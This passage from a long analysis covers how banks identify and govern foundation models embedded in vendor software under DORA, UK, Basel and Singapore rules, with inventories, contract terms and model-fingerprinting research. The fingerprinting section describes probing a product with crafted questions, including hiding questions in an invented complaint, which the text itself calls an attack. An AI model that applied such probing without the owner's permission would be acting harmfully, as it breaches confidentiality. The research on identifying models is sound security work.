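Which of these duties apply to the Dublin bank depends partly on whether its complaints software and the model behind it are ICT services. DORA defines these as digital and data services that a company provides through ICT systems to internal or external users on an ongoing basis. The complaints software clearly fits. The model provider's service probably fits too, although the definition doesn't mention AI, because the provider returns text over the internet, through its own systems, to a vendor with a standing account. The provider is also a subcontractor in any ordinary sense, because the vendor needs the model to produce something it has promised the bank, although the vendor might argue that it is merely using a tool.

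If the vendor runs an open-weight model on its own servers, there is no model provider for the subcontracting rules to cover. The summary is still part of the vendor's ICT service, and the bank can hold the vendor to its targets.

It is harder to decide whether the feature supports a critical or important function. The first step is to assess the function itself, complaint handling, separately from the software. Under EU payments law, a bank generally has fifteen business days to answer a complaint about a payment. If its complaint handling is defective often enough, the bank breaks that law repeatedly. A bank with 20,000 complaints a month should therefore probably treat complaint handling as important. DORA's word "defective" plainly covers a summary that omits the disputed payment, but the American proposal's "disrupted" may not.

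The bank still has to ask whether the summary supports that function to any real extent. As with the American question of whether a subcontractor is integral, the answer depends on how much employees rely on the five-line summary instead of the letters, and it can change over time. The delegated regulation requires periodic reassessment that takes account of changes in the functions a service supports.

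The register entries follow from these answers.

| Company | Complaint handling is not critical or important | Complaint handling is critical or important |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints vendor | Listed | Listed, first in the chain |
| Model provider, through the vendor's account | Need not be listed | Listed if its service effectively underpins the vendor's |
| Cloud host of the model provider | Need not be listed | Same test |
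| Developer of an open-weight model that the vendor runs itself | Need not be listed | Need not be listed, since it provides no ongoing service |
| The same model provider, under the bank's own contract for a staff assistant | Listed for the assistant | Listed for the assistant, with a separate place in the complaints chain if it meets the test |

The words "effectively underpin" leave the bank some room to omit the model provider, because an outage at the provider would hardly interrupt the vendor's service. But the test also covers security, and the provider receives the text of every complaint, so the bank should list it. Adding the entry would take little effort and would also reveal the overlap with the staff assistant.

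Suppose the vendor adds its summaries in a routine update, as in the original example. If the contract did not permit the vendor to subcontract this part of the service, the bank may have grounds to terminate. If it did, the vendor still owes the bank notice and time to object, because hiring a model provider for the first time is surely a material change to its subcontracting. Replacing one provider with another is probably material too. It is much less clear that the vendor owes notice when the same provider puts a new model behind the same name, because the subcontractor is unchanged and the delegated regulation deals with subcontracting arrangements rather than the technology a subcontractor uses.

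The inspection condition could cause the most trouble. A small vendor on its provider's standard terms cannot promise a bank in Dublin the right to inspect the provider, so the regulation, read literally, forbids the bank to sign the contract. The bank could ask the vendor to reach the model through a larger company that grants inspection rights, avoid using the feature for critical work, or decide that the summary doesn't support an important function. Banks may be tempted by the last option, so a supervisor should look closely at any bank that classifies a feature this way soon after a provider has refused an audit clause.

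DORA covers ICT services, a limit that banks could overlook. The European Banking Authority published new guidelines on third-party risk on September 18, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains that they cover services other than ICT. If the Dublin bank hired a call centre to answer complaints, and the call centre's staff used a foundation model to draft replies, the contract would probably fall under these guidelines. The model would be reading the same letters, but as part of a purchased service instead of purchased software.

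### Direct supervision of critical providers

In the EU, DORA lets the three European Supervisory Authorities designate a technology company as critical to the financial sector and oversee it themselves, so the task doesn't fall entirely to banks. Their first list, published on November 18, 2025, has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) also names IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group.

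*The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), an announcement from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), describes how the authorities chose the providers. They collected the registers that financial firms keep, then assessed each provider's systemic importance, its role in critical or important functions and how easily customers could replace it. They gave the providers a chance to respond before making the final decision.

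The method is weak for embedded models because banks may treat AI features as conveniences and leave the model providers out of their registers. The data would then understate how much the sector relies on those providers. The authorities can look for other evidence, but the Dublin bank's choice about one register entry still has a very slight effect on which providers come under European supervision.

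One of the three authorities serves as lead overseer for each critical provider. It can demand information, investigate, inspect, and impose daily fines on a provider that does not cooperate. Its recommendations are not binding, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, require banks to stop using a provider that does not address the risk. The system has been fully operational since January 2026, and Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) predicts that overseers will pay particular attention to subcontracting.

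Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that European regulators could have limited control over American cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The same doubt would apply to the largest American model developers.

The EU list names no company for its role as a model developer. Google develops models, but the list names its cloud business, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. He gave no timetable, and the authorities announced no new designation of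 an AI developer.

The United Kingdom has a similar system, the Critical Third Parties regime. The Treasury decides which companies to designate, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee them together. The rules have existed since January 2025 but did not apply to any company until July 13, 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists the four companies that came under oversight that day: the British or European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

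Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of 2026. In April its chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Three months later the Treasury met the committee's demand for cloud companies but not for AI companies. It may still add others, since HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* describes a rolling regime with no legal limit on the number of companies.

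The cloud designations reach some embedded models. If the complaints vendor calls its model through Microsoft's cloud, a supervised company passes the letters to the model and returns the summaries. Regulators can ask that company whether its service would survive a failure. They are much less likely to ask whether the summaries are accurate, because the FCA describes UK oversight as limited to the resilience of the services that supervised companies provide to financial firms.

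While the regime was still a proposal, the FCA took a broader view, suggesting that it could cover the "systemic use of a common AI model", according to Pinsent Masons, with data bias and model robustness as examples. If the Treasury ever designates a model developer, this would be the most useful part of the regime for banks with embedded models. A regulator could ask how the developer tests a new version before thousands of products start to use it, a question on which banks and small vendors could make little progress themselves.

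Even then, financial firms in both the EU and the UK would remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. Under the delegated regulation, banks consider whether a subcontractor is subject to European oversight, so a designation would count in a provider's favour.

### Subcontractors and embedded AI in the Basel, UK and Singapore texts

The Basel Committee finalised its principles in December 2025, but they have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. The committee asks banks to consider the risks from a vendor's nth parties throughout the relationship, with more effort where the service is critical. It wrote the principles to apply to any technology, including embedded models.

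British banks have faced detailed expectations for longer. In its supervisory statement on outsourcing, in effect since March 2022, the PRA asks a bank to consider the risks of *sub-outsourcing* (a supplier passing work on) before it signs a material contract. The contract should say whether the supplier may do this, require advance notice of planned changes, and let the bank object or terminate if a change would increase its risk. Subcontractors should grant the bank and the regulators access and audit rights equivalent to those the supplier grants. The substance is close to the EU's delegated regulation, but these are expectations, so a bank has more room to explain a gap.

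The PRA is also more helpful than the American agencies on testing. Its model risk principles apply to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. They cover models bought from vendors and define a model broadly enough to include methods with qualitative outputs. Software that writes a five-line summary can therefore count as a model under the principles, although the American model risk guidance does not cover it.

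Singapore deals with AI more directly. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and AI agents. Each institution would identify where it uses AI, keep an inventory, and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. The reliance rating would capture employees' growing reliance on the complaint summaries. The controls would also apply to AI from third parties.

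In a December 2024 review, MAS described banks that were adding contract clauses requiring vendors to notify them when they introduce AI into a product. Such a clause is simpler than DORA's procedure because nobody has to decide first whether the function is critical or the change is material. It would also cover an open-weight model running on the vendor's own servers, which the EU's subcontracting rules do not cover.

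### Whether these rules prescribe too much

The Consumer Bankers Association reports that some participants at the May 2026 roundtable found both DORA and the MAS guidelines on third parties too rigid about subcontractors. They preferred the 2023 American guidance because it explicitly lets a bank enter a relationship on a risk-based judgment, even when the third party has more information or bargaining power.

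The inspection condition supports their case. An American bank whose vendor cannot obtain audit rights from a model provider can record the gap and carry on. If complaint handling counts as important, the Dublin bank has to obtain the rights or do without the feature. Yet it would learn almost nothing from inspecting the provider about whether the summaries are complete.

The strict duties in the EU's delegated regulation are narrower than they look. They apply only to critical or important functions, and the European Commission requires firms to take account of their size and risk profile in applying them. The Commission also removed the draft article that reached furthest down the subcontracting chain. It regulates subcontracting on the grounds that indirect reliance on subcontractors can leave a bank unable to identify its own risks. That concern applies to a bank that learns about a model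 from a routine software update.

The American participants valued the detail in the 2023 guidance as leverage over vendors, which also weakens their complaint. A compulsory clause should help more, because a vendor that wants to sell to European banks will get the same demand from all of them and cannot easily dismiss it as one customer's fussiness. Small American banks have the least bargaining power, so they would probably gain the most from such a rule.

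The case for legal requirements is therefore strongest for advance notice and the right to object. A vendor can give both without its model provider's cooperation, and the bank receives them while it can still influence the choice of model. The case is weak for inspection rights at a provider that serves thousands of companies. A regulator is better placed to inspect such a provider, but neither the EU nor the UK has yet designated a specialist model developer.

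## Finding out which products contain a foundation model

A bank can object to a model provider, ask about its terms or enter it in a DORA register only once it knows that software it has bought uses that provider. The fictional bank's contract and due diligence file predate the update that added the summaries, so neither mentions a model.

Jeannie Pumphrey, a veteran risk manager, warns in WatersTechnology's *Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it's too late* that vendors' AI plans can take banks by surprise. Since the 2023 guidance, banks have put much of their effort into stronger due diligence, most of which happens before purchase.

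Vendors' wording also makes foundation models harder to find. One vendor advertises "AI-powered routing" that is only a rule sending any letter with the word "attorney" to a senior employee. Another adds a button marked "Summarise" and never mentions AI. A bank that searches its contracts and brochures for "AI" will list the routing rule and miss the foundation model behind the button. Some vendors also have legitimate reasons not to disclose their model. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) explains that services may hide which model they use so that they can upgrade freely and give attackers less information.

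### Questionnaires and release notes

Banks need to ask their vendors hard questions about AI, McKenzie (2026) argues in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*. "Do you use AI?" is a poor one, because both vendors above could answer it wrongly in good faith. Questions about what the product does are harder to misread:

1. Does any feature, including optional and trial features, write, summarise, translate, transcribe or answer questions?
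2. Which company developed the model behind it, and which company runs it?
3. What data from our bank does the model receive?
4. Is the feature on for us today, and who can switch it off?

A questionnaire is one of the few methods that can reveal an open-weight model on the vendor's own servers, because no outside company appears in the other records. Its accuracy depends on the person who fills it in, who may work in sales and not know which models the product uses. The answers also go out of date. If a bank asks once a year and vendors launch features at random times, a new feature goes unnoticed for six months on average.

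Release notes, in which the vendor lists what changed in each version, can close that gap. The complaints vendor's note might have read "Cases now open with a short summary", which is enough for an alert reader to suspect a foundation model. It is safest to assume that any new feature that writes or summarises contains one until the vendor answers the four questions. Release notes work less well when the vendor replaces one provider with another, because nothing on the screen changes and the vendor may not think the change is worth announcing. Someone also has to read them, preferably the employee who runs the product day to day.

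### Subprocessor lists

European data-protection law gives banks another source of information. A company that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation before it passes the data to another company (a *subprocessor*). Even with a general authorisation, it must tell the customer about new or replacement subprocessors so that the customer can object. Vendors commonly do this by publishing a list, which American banks can read too. Microsoft lists every AI subprocessor that it authorises to process customer or personal data, and customers can subscribe to notices of changes.

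The complaint letters are full of personal data, so if the vendor has European customers and uses the same provider for them, the provider should be on the vendor's list. A vendor that sells only to American banks may not have such a list.

Even a well-kept list can miss a model. A vendor that already rents servers from Amazon may have no new name to add when it starts calling a model through Amazon's cloud, and an open-weight model on the vendor's own servers adds no name either. The list also usually covers the whole vendor, so a bank that buys one of its six products cannot tell whether that product uses a listed provider. The provider might serve only the vendor's help desk. Microsoft says it may use AI subprocessors for troubleshooting and building features, as well as in the features customers see. When a new AI company appears on a list, the bank should therefore ask the vendor which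 products use it before adding the name to its inventory.

### How Anthropic's models arrived in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office programs. In September 2025 Microsoft began offering Anthropic's Claude models alongside OpenAI's in some Copilot features, but a customer's administrator had to switch the Claude models on. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025), Microsoft told customers that its own agreements and its commitments on data location, audit, service levels and copyright claims did not apply to this use. Anthropic's commercial terms and data processing agreement applied instead. A bank that opted in therefore had a direct arrangement with Anthropic, which made Anthropic a third party.

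On December 8, 2025, Microsoft told administrators that it was reversing both the contract terms and the default setting for Anthropic's Claude models. The notice, *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences*, appeared in the message centre, which Microsoft uses for service announcements. It said that Anthropic was now a Microsoft subprocessor. From January 7, 2026, Microsoft's own terms and data protection addendum would cover the Claude models, and the models would be on by default for most commercial customers. They would be off in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), and unavailable in government clouds.

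The change gave banks better contract terms but less control over whether to accept a new model provider. Anthropic became a fourth party under Microsoft's supervision, and Microsoft extended its copyright commitment to Claude in the products that commitment covers. But an American bank that did nothing for thirty days accepted the new provider by default. The bank also could not tell from the notice which day Claude would start handling its data, because Microsoft rolled out the change in phases and reported on February 2 that one feature, the Researcher agent, was running late.

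In spring 2026 Microsoft added a separate setting for Claude in its office programs, on by default for European accounts created after March 25. Claude processes data outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. Microsoft's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* warned customers who kept the setting on that processing for Excel and PowerPoint would leave the boundary from May 4. Microsoft (2026) announced on April 30 that Claude would be off by default for document editing in Word in the EU, EFTA and the UK, and on by default elsewhere. A European administrator who checked only the general switch for Anthropic could easily have missed the separate setting for office programs.

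The terms also vary by model. A later version of Microsoft's page makes an exception to its usual terms for models labelled "Preview models with Data Retention". One task can also involve two providers, since Researcher can write a report with one model and improve it with another.

Microsoft probably told its customers more than most vendors would. It named the provider, gave a date, provided an off switch and marked Copilot's screens when Claude was in use. But such notices go to Microsoft 365 administrators, who tend to work in IT and can agree to a new subcontractor without the vendor risk team hearing of it. A bank can fix this by copying the notices to that team and, as Microsoft advises, checking the settings directly.

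### AI bills of materials

A *software bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An *AI bill of materials* adds the models, the data behind them and the services they call. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials in seven groups: the bill of materials itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

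A bank could answer most of its questions about the complaints product from a few of the fields, including the model's name, version and producer, how the system uses data, and the outside services that receive data. The field for outside services would reveal the call to the model provider. But the guidance is voluntary, and a vendor that cannot learn the version from the provider should enter "unknown". In July, the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners updated their guidance for ordinary software lists in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). *CISA Releases Updates for Software BOMs* reports that this guidance now extends to AI and to software that vendors host.

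*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested how much such lists would contain if software compiled them automatically. The study ran a generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The lists scored 54.3 out of 100 on average. Basic identification was nearly always present, while the part on evaluation, limitations and ethical considerations averaged 19.5 per cent. These gaps matter less for an inventory, because the bank mainly needs to identify the model. But the generator relies on Hugging Face pages, which describe models that anyone can download. It would find no information there about a closed model that the complaints vendor rents, so the vendor would have to complete the list by hand.

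A bank should not count on receiving such a list. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) is still exploring how to create supply and demand for them. Large banks could help by asking vendors for the G7 fields when contracts come up for renewal, even if the information arrives in a spreadsheet.

### Network records

If the bank runs the software on its own computers, it can check for a foundation model without the vendor's cooperation. A firewall records which outside addresses each server contacts, so the bank can easily spot a document-search tool that connects to OpenAI or Anthropic whenever an employee types a question. The contents are encrypted, but the destination is usually enough to show that the tool uses a model. This method also finds features that the vendor's sales staff have forgotten.

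Monitoring the bank's network traffic fails for the complaints product, because the vendor's server contacts the model provider from outside the bank's network. It can also miss software on the bank's premises that sends its requests through the vendor's servers first or includes a small model that runs locally.

### Identifying a model from its answers

When a vendor will not name its model, the bank might try to identify it from its writing. Asking the model is unreliable. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64 per cent of new conversations. An operator can also use hidden instructions to make a model give any name.

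Researchers call the more careful approach *fingerprinting*. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, built an early tool for it, meant for security testers, and later methods still use it for comparison. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected about 50 promising questions, such as who created the model, or a harmful request that models refuse in characteristic words. A good question draws different answers from different models, but similar answers from one model under different instructions. A search program picked the eight that worked best together.
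2. They simulated applications on 42 models, giving each model 75 combinations of hidden instructions, randomness settings and techniques such as document retrieval, and recorded the answers.
3. They converted each question and answer into a list of numbers and trained a small neural network to match the patterns to the models.
4. They tested the network on instructions and settings that it had not seen in training.

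The tool identified the right model 95.3 per cent of the time with all eight questions, and about 90 per cent of the time with only the first three. When the researchers left a model out of training and gave the tool only a stored signature for it, accuracy was 81.2 per cent.

Models are harder to identify inside a finished product, partly because long, specialised instructions change how they answer. Li and colleagues tested LLMmap under 18 sets of hidden instructions, ten of them in the style of real services. When its reference answers came from models with plain general instructions, it named the right model in 36.6 per cent of cases. Filters are a bigger obstacle. One that blocks off-topic questions rejected 133 of LLMmap's 144 attempts.

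Li and colleagues propose AdaptPrint, which identifies the model in a product by comparing the product's answers with those of 27 candidate models. The tester first asks the product and every candidate the same question on the product's topic. The tester then gives each candidate the beginning of the product's answer and compares its continuation with the rest of that answer. Finally, the tester asks the product and the candidates the same follow-up question. The method picks the candidate whose responses are closest to the product's in wording and meaning. With three opening questions, it was right 80.6 per cent of the time, and the off-topic filter rejected 3 of its 54 questions. It costs about $0.044 per product. The method assumes that one model gives all the answers, which is false if the vendor routes requests among several.

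Fine-tuning makes a model harder to identify, but its output often stays close to its parent's (*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, 2025). AdaptPrint traced two fine-tuned models to their parent in 8 of 12 trials. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests descent more directly. It finds multiple-choice questions to which the parent consistently gives the same wrong answer and unrelated models seldom do, then counts how often the suspect model repeats the parent's mistakes. Across 91 deployments with varied settings, the test caught 93.5 per cent of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated ones. It could be used to check a vendor's claim to have built "our own model", but only against a parent whose internal scores for each possible answer the tester can read, so it suits open-weight models. The test also assumes that the vendor does not try to evade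 it.

Earlier text in a conversation also misleads these tests. Tian found that a model that takes over a conversation midway picks up the style of the model before it. One detector caught DeepSeek's model replacing Claude Sonnet 97 per cent of the time in separate conversations, but 72 per cent of the time after a handover. Some tests wrongly flagged genuine models in long conversations. Tian's remedy is to send the same conversation to the genuine model and check whether the suspect answer stands out from its answers. A vendor that buys its model through a reseller could do this, but the bank could not because it does not have the vendor's hidden instructions.

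Fingerprinting is close to useless for the complaints product. Users can't ask the product questions, and its five-line summaries provide little text to compare. An employee could hide questions in an invented complaint, but that is a kind of attack on the vendor's system. Pasquini and colleagues insist on the owner's explicit permission for any test, since probing may break confidentiality agreements. A vendor willing to give permission would probably name the model if asked. Even correctly identifying the model would not show which company runs it and receives the letters. Fingerprinting is better for checking a vendor's doubtful answer about a chat product than for finding models.

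### An inventory entry for the complaints product

Suppose an employee notices the new summaries, the bank sends the four questions, and the vendor answers most of them. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Complaint handling, hosted by the vendor |
| AI feature | Five-line summary of each case, added in a routine update after the contract |
| Model provider | Provider A, through the vendor's account |
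| Where the model runs | Provider A's cloud host; region not confirmed |
| Model | General name, with no dated snapshot |
| Data sent | Full letters and call notes, including names and account details |
| How employees use it | They read it first and choose a category; they must open the letter before closing the case |
| Off switch | Vendor can turn it off for the whole bank |
| Other products with Provider A | Staff chat assistant, under the bank's own contract |
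| Not known | How long Provider A keeps the letters |
| Evidence | Vendor's written answers, with the date |
| Owner and next check | Head of complaints; at every release note, and in six months at the latest |

The vendor supplies the information for most rows, and the bank fills in the rows on its employees and its other products. The "not known" row is worth keeping even when it is embarrassing, because the next person can use it to see what to ask. The evidence row separates what the vendor put in writing from what somebody remembers from a call.

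### Listing everything or only the higher-risk products

An entry like this takes time, mostly spent waiting for vendors. Suppose a bank has 300 products, 80 of which contain a foundation model. If a quick check takes half an hour and a full entry takes eight hours, checking every product would take 150 hours and completing the 80 entries would take 640, which together is about five months' work for one person. If only 15 of the 80 matter much, full entries for those would take 120 hours.

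The bank cannot pick out the 15 products without looking at the rest. It rated the complaints product's vendor before the summaries existed, so the rating doesn't cover where the letters go now. A bank with a short list would also miss how many of its minor products depend on the same provider. The argument for listing only the 15 is still reasonable, because entries go out of date and 15 maintained entries are better than 80 neglected ones. The looser American proposal of 2026 would also support the shorter list.

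A compromise takes 270 hours in this example. The bank gives every product the half-hour check and records in one line whether it contains a model, who runs the model and whether customer data reaches it. The bank writes a full entry only if the model receives a large amount of customer data or if employees act on its output without looking at the original. The complaints product therefore gets a full entry, and a tool that suggests titles for internal slides gets only the one line.

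Vendors could take over the half-hour checks by publishing their answers to the four questions. Ni reports that community bank executives want regulatory standards for the added risk from vendors' AI, and a standard disclosure of this kind would be an easy first step.

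## Due diligence and contract terms for a provider the bank has no contract with

The inventory entry for the complaints product is incomplete because the bank does not know how long Provider A keeps customers' letters. Provider A has the vendor as its customer and is unlikely to discuss the account with anyone else. The bank therefore has to ask the vendor, assess whatever document the vendor supplies, and write the retention period into the vendor's contract.

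Neither the bank's approval of the vendor nor its approval of Provider A covers the complaint letters, so neither replaces this work. The bank has used the vendor for years and has already vetted Provider A for the staff chat assistant. But the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC warn in their 2023 guidance that experience with a company is no substitute for due diligence, which should fit the specific activity.

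### Six questions for the vendor

A bank can find a foundation model in purchased software by asking a few quick questions, but it needs better questions to decide whether to accept the model. The answers below are invented. Those in the last column are typical of what a busy vendor might send, and most of them could be true.

| Question | An answer the bank can use | An answer that leaves the bank where it was |
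|---|---|---|
| Which model writes the summaries, and who runs it? | A named, dated snapshot, run by Provider A in Virginia | "A leading large language model" |
| What data leaves your systems? | Full letters and call notes, with account numbers masked | "Only what the feature needs" |
| How long does the provider keep it, and who can read it? | 30 days; provider staff can read text that its filters flag | "All data is encrypted" |
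| Does anyone train a model on it? | Neither Provider A nor we do; a screenshot of the setting is attached | "Provider A does not train on customer data" |
| Who tested the model on complaints? | We compared 400 summaries with their letters in May, and two left out a grievance | "Provider A tests its models extensively" |
| What happens when it fails? | In an outage, cases open without a summary; we answer reports of bad summaries within two days | "99.9 per cent uptime" |

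The weak answer on training is easy to miss because it covers Provider A but not the vendor, which also holds the letters and might use them to fine-tune its own model. *CTR Aggregation* (2026), a newsletter for community bankers, describes vendors that seek the right to reuse "aggregated" or "de-identified" client data to train models or develop products.

The question about testing is the one most worth pursuing with the vendor. Provider A cannot answer it, so if the vendor can't either, nobody has tested the product for the bank's use.

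### Security audits and management certificates

Many vendors will answer a questionnaire about AI by attaching a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which follows rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor's managers describe their system and state that its controls meet certain criteria, and an independent accounting firm examines the controls and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

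Every SOC 2 report covers security. The vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or *processing integrity*, which concerns whether the system processes data completely and accurately. Only processing integrity comes close to covering a missing grievance, but the accountants would examine the vendor's controls, such as a monthly review of sample summaries, and not judge the summaries themselves.

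The report must also address the vendor's own suppliers, which it calls subservice organisations. Under the *inclusive* method, the accountants examine the supplier's relevant controls too. Under the more common *carve-out* method, the vendor names the supplier or describes its service and lists the controls it assumes the supplier has, but the accountants do not examine them. The vendor's clean report may therefore contain no evidence about the supplier.

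The bank should check the list of subservice organisations in the vendor's SOC 2 report before reading the auditor's opinion. If Provider A is missing, the period under examination may have ended before the summaries appeared, or the vendor may not consider Provider A a supplier. If Provider A is listed but carved out, the bank needs Provider A's own SOC 2 report. Model providers usually share these reports with customers under confidentiality terms, so the vendor may need permission to pass one on. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC similarly suggest that a bank consider whether a report's scope is relevant to the activity and whether the results call for a closer look at the vendor's contractors.

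An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate seems more relevant because the standard is about AI. Published in 2023, the standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and oversight of suppliers. A certification body audits the organisation against those requirements and issues a certificate with a stated scope.

The auditors certify the management system and do not rate any model or product. A vendor that followed a sound process could hold the certificate and still have a poor summary feature. The certificate is more useful for identifying documents the bank can request. The standard requires an organisation to assess the effects of its AI systems on people, so a vendor whose certificate covers the complaints product should have such an assessment on file. The bank can ask to see it, and if the vendor cannot produce one, the bank has reason to doubt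 the certificate.

### What model providers publish

A *system card* is a report that a provider releases with a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long ones that describe their tests for dangerous abilities, harmful answers, invented facts and misbehaviour, sometimes with results from outside testers. Providers write these cards about their own products, but they often include unflattering results, which can help a bank learn where a model tends to go wrong. If a card describes errors on very long texts, for example, the bank should check the summaries of its longest letters first.

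The provider tests the model alone or with the provider's own instructions, so the results on a model card may not apply to the complaints product, which writes five-line summaries under the vendor's instructions. The bank also has to know which card to read, and the general name in the vendor's software is not enough to identify it. If the vendor has fine-tuned the model, the card describes the model before fine-tuning.

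Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to give non-public documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. This documentation must include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its release date, its architecture and number of parameters, the length of text it can handle, and information about its training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

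The Act gives this information to the vendor, because the vendor builds the model into a product. The bank has no right to receive it from the provider. A bank in Dublin can still ask the vendor for a copy or a summary, and the vendor would struggle to claim that no such document exists. A vendor that sells only in the United States would find it harder to insist that the provider supply one. The document helps the vendor use the model properly, but the Act's list of contents does not include how long the provider keeps customers' text or how well the model summarises complaints.

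The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores providers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, such as whether they describe their training data or their policy on user data. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 the year before to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The large American developers whose models banks are most likely to find in their software scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens once people use their models.

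The index measures disclosure, so a high score is no evidence that a model writes good summaries. The index is more useful for deciding which questions to drop. If a provider has never disclosed what its training data contains, the complaints vendor will not know either, and sending the vendor more reminders will not help. The bank can note the gap once and focus on retention and testing, where the vendor can find the answers.

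### Flow-down terms

Questionnaire answers describe conditions only at the time they are given, so the bank writes them into the vendor's contract as ongoing commitments. It also uses *flow-down terms*, which require the vendor to impose matching duties on its own suppliers. Five kinds of flow-down terms matter for an embedded model.

*Audit.* The contract can list the audit reports that the bank will receive, as the 2023 guidance suggests. The bank can reasonably seek the right to receive Provider A's SOC 2 report through the vendor, but an American bank that buys only one feature can't reasonably expect the right to visit Provider A's data centres.

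*Data use.* The 2023 guidance suggests limits on how the vendor and its subcontractors use customer information. For AI, the bank should specify that nobody may train a model on its data, pool it with other clients' data, or treat it as free to use once names are removed. A complaint letter can identify a customer without her name through details such as being charged twice for one overdraft on a certain day in a certain town.

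Notice periods add up along the chain. If Provider A has 72 hours to tell the vendor about a breach and the vendor has another 72 to tell the bank, customers may wait six days before the bank knows. The bank can shorten only the vendor's period. It can also widen the definition of an incident, which usually means a security breach, to include a run of defective summaries. The agencies suggest that a breach notice include an estimate of the effects and the corrective action, and the same contents would suit a notice about bad output.

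*Liability.* The bank should make the vendor liable for its subcontractors and check, as the agencies suggest, that any cap on the vendor's liability is in proportion to the bank's possible loss. Suppose the vendor pays Provider A one cent per summary, and Provider A's contract caps its liability at a year's fees. The fictional bank's 240,000 complaints a year bring Provider A $2,400. If the vendor has 50 such customers, the most it could recover for all of them together is $120,000. If Provider A leaks the letters, the vendor has to cover the rest of the loss itself or through its insurance, so the bank should read the vendor's insurance certificate as well as the liability clause.

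The provider's usage policy can restrict how the bank uses the vendor's software. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas that included finance and credit. If the bank automatically rejected complaints based on the software's summaries, it might put the vendor in breach of a policy the bank had never read. The provider could then suspend the vendor's account, and the vendor's other bank customers would lose their summaries too. The bank should ask the vendor for the policy and for a warning if the provider threatens suspension.

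The agencies also suggest an escrow agreement for purchased software, under which the bank gets the source code if the vendor becomes insolvent. For the complaints product, the source code would include the hidden instructions, which are worth having, but not the model. The bank would need its own account with Provider A before the code could produce any summaries.

### Where the promises break

A bank can often check the vendor's promises against the provider's published terms. For example, a version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government buyers allows a customer to use the service to power products that it offers to its own customers, as the complaints vendor does. The "customer" in these terms is the vendor, so the vendor makes the choices and receives the protections.

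Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company designate certain models as "Covered Models". Anthropic may keep customers' prompts to these models and the outputs, and may review both for safety. This overrides any earlier zero data retention agreement, in which Anthropic promised the customer to keep none of this data.

This could break a promise to the bank without anyone acting in bad faith. For example, the vendor negotiates zero data retention with Anthropic and writes "our provider does not store your letters" into the bank's contract. A year later, a developer at the vendor switches to a newer Anthropic model because it writes better summaries. The newer model is a Covered Model, so Anthropic may now keep the letters. The vendor's contract with the bank is now wrong, but the subprocessor list has not changed.

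The clause still applies when a vendor buys the model through a cloud company. Normally, Anthropic has no access to a vendor's text when the vendor uses its models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. For Covered Models, Anthropic may retain and review that text, which it handles under its own data processing agreement. A bank that lists only Amazon in its inventory would then be missing a second company that holds its letters. Microsoft's exception for preview models with data retention creates a similar problem in Copilot.

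Other clauses open smaller gaps between what a bank wants and what the vendor has.

| What the bank wants | What Anthropic's terms provide | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains on the letters | The main agreement prohibits it, but a customer can switch on a mode that lets Anthropic train on the data it submits | The vendor controls the switch |
| The letters do not shape a model that serves other banks | A customer may fine-tune a model on its own data, for its own use | "Its own use" can mean a product that the vendor sells to the bank's competitors |
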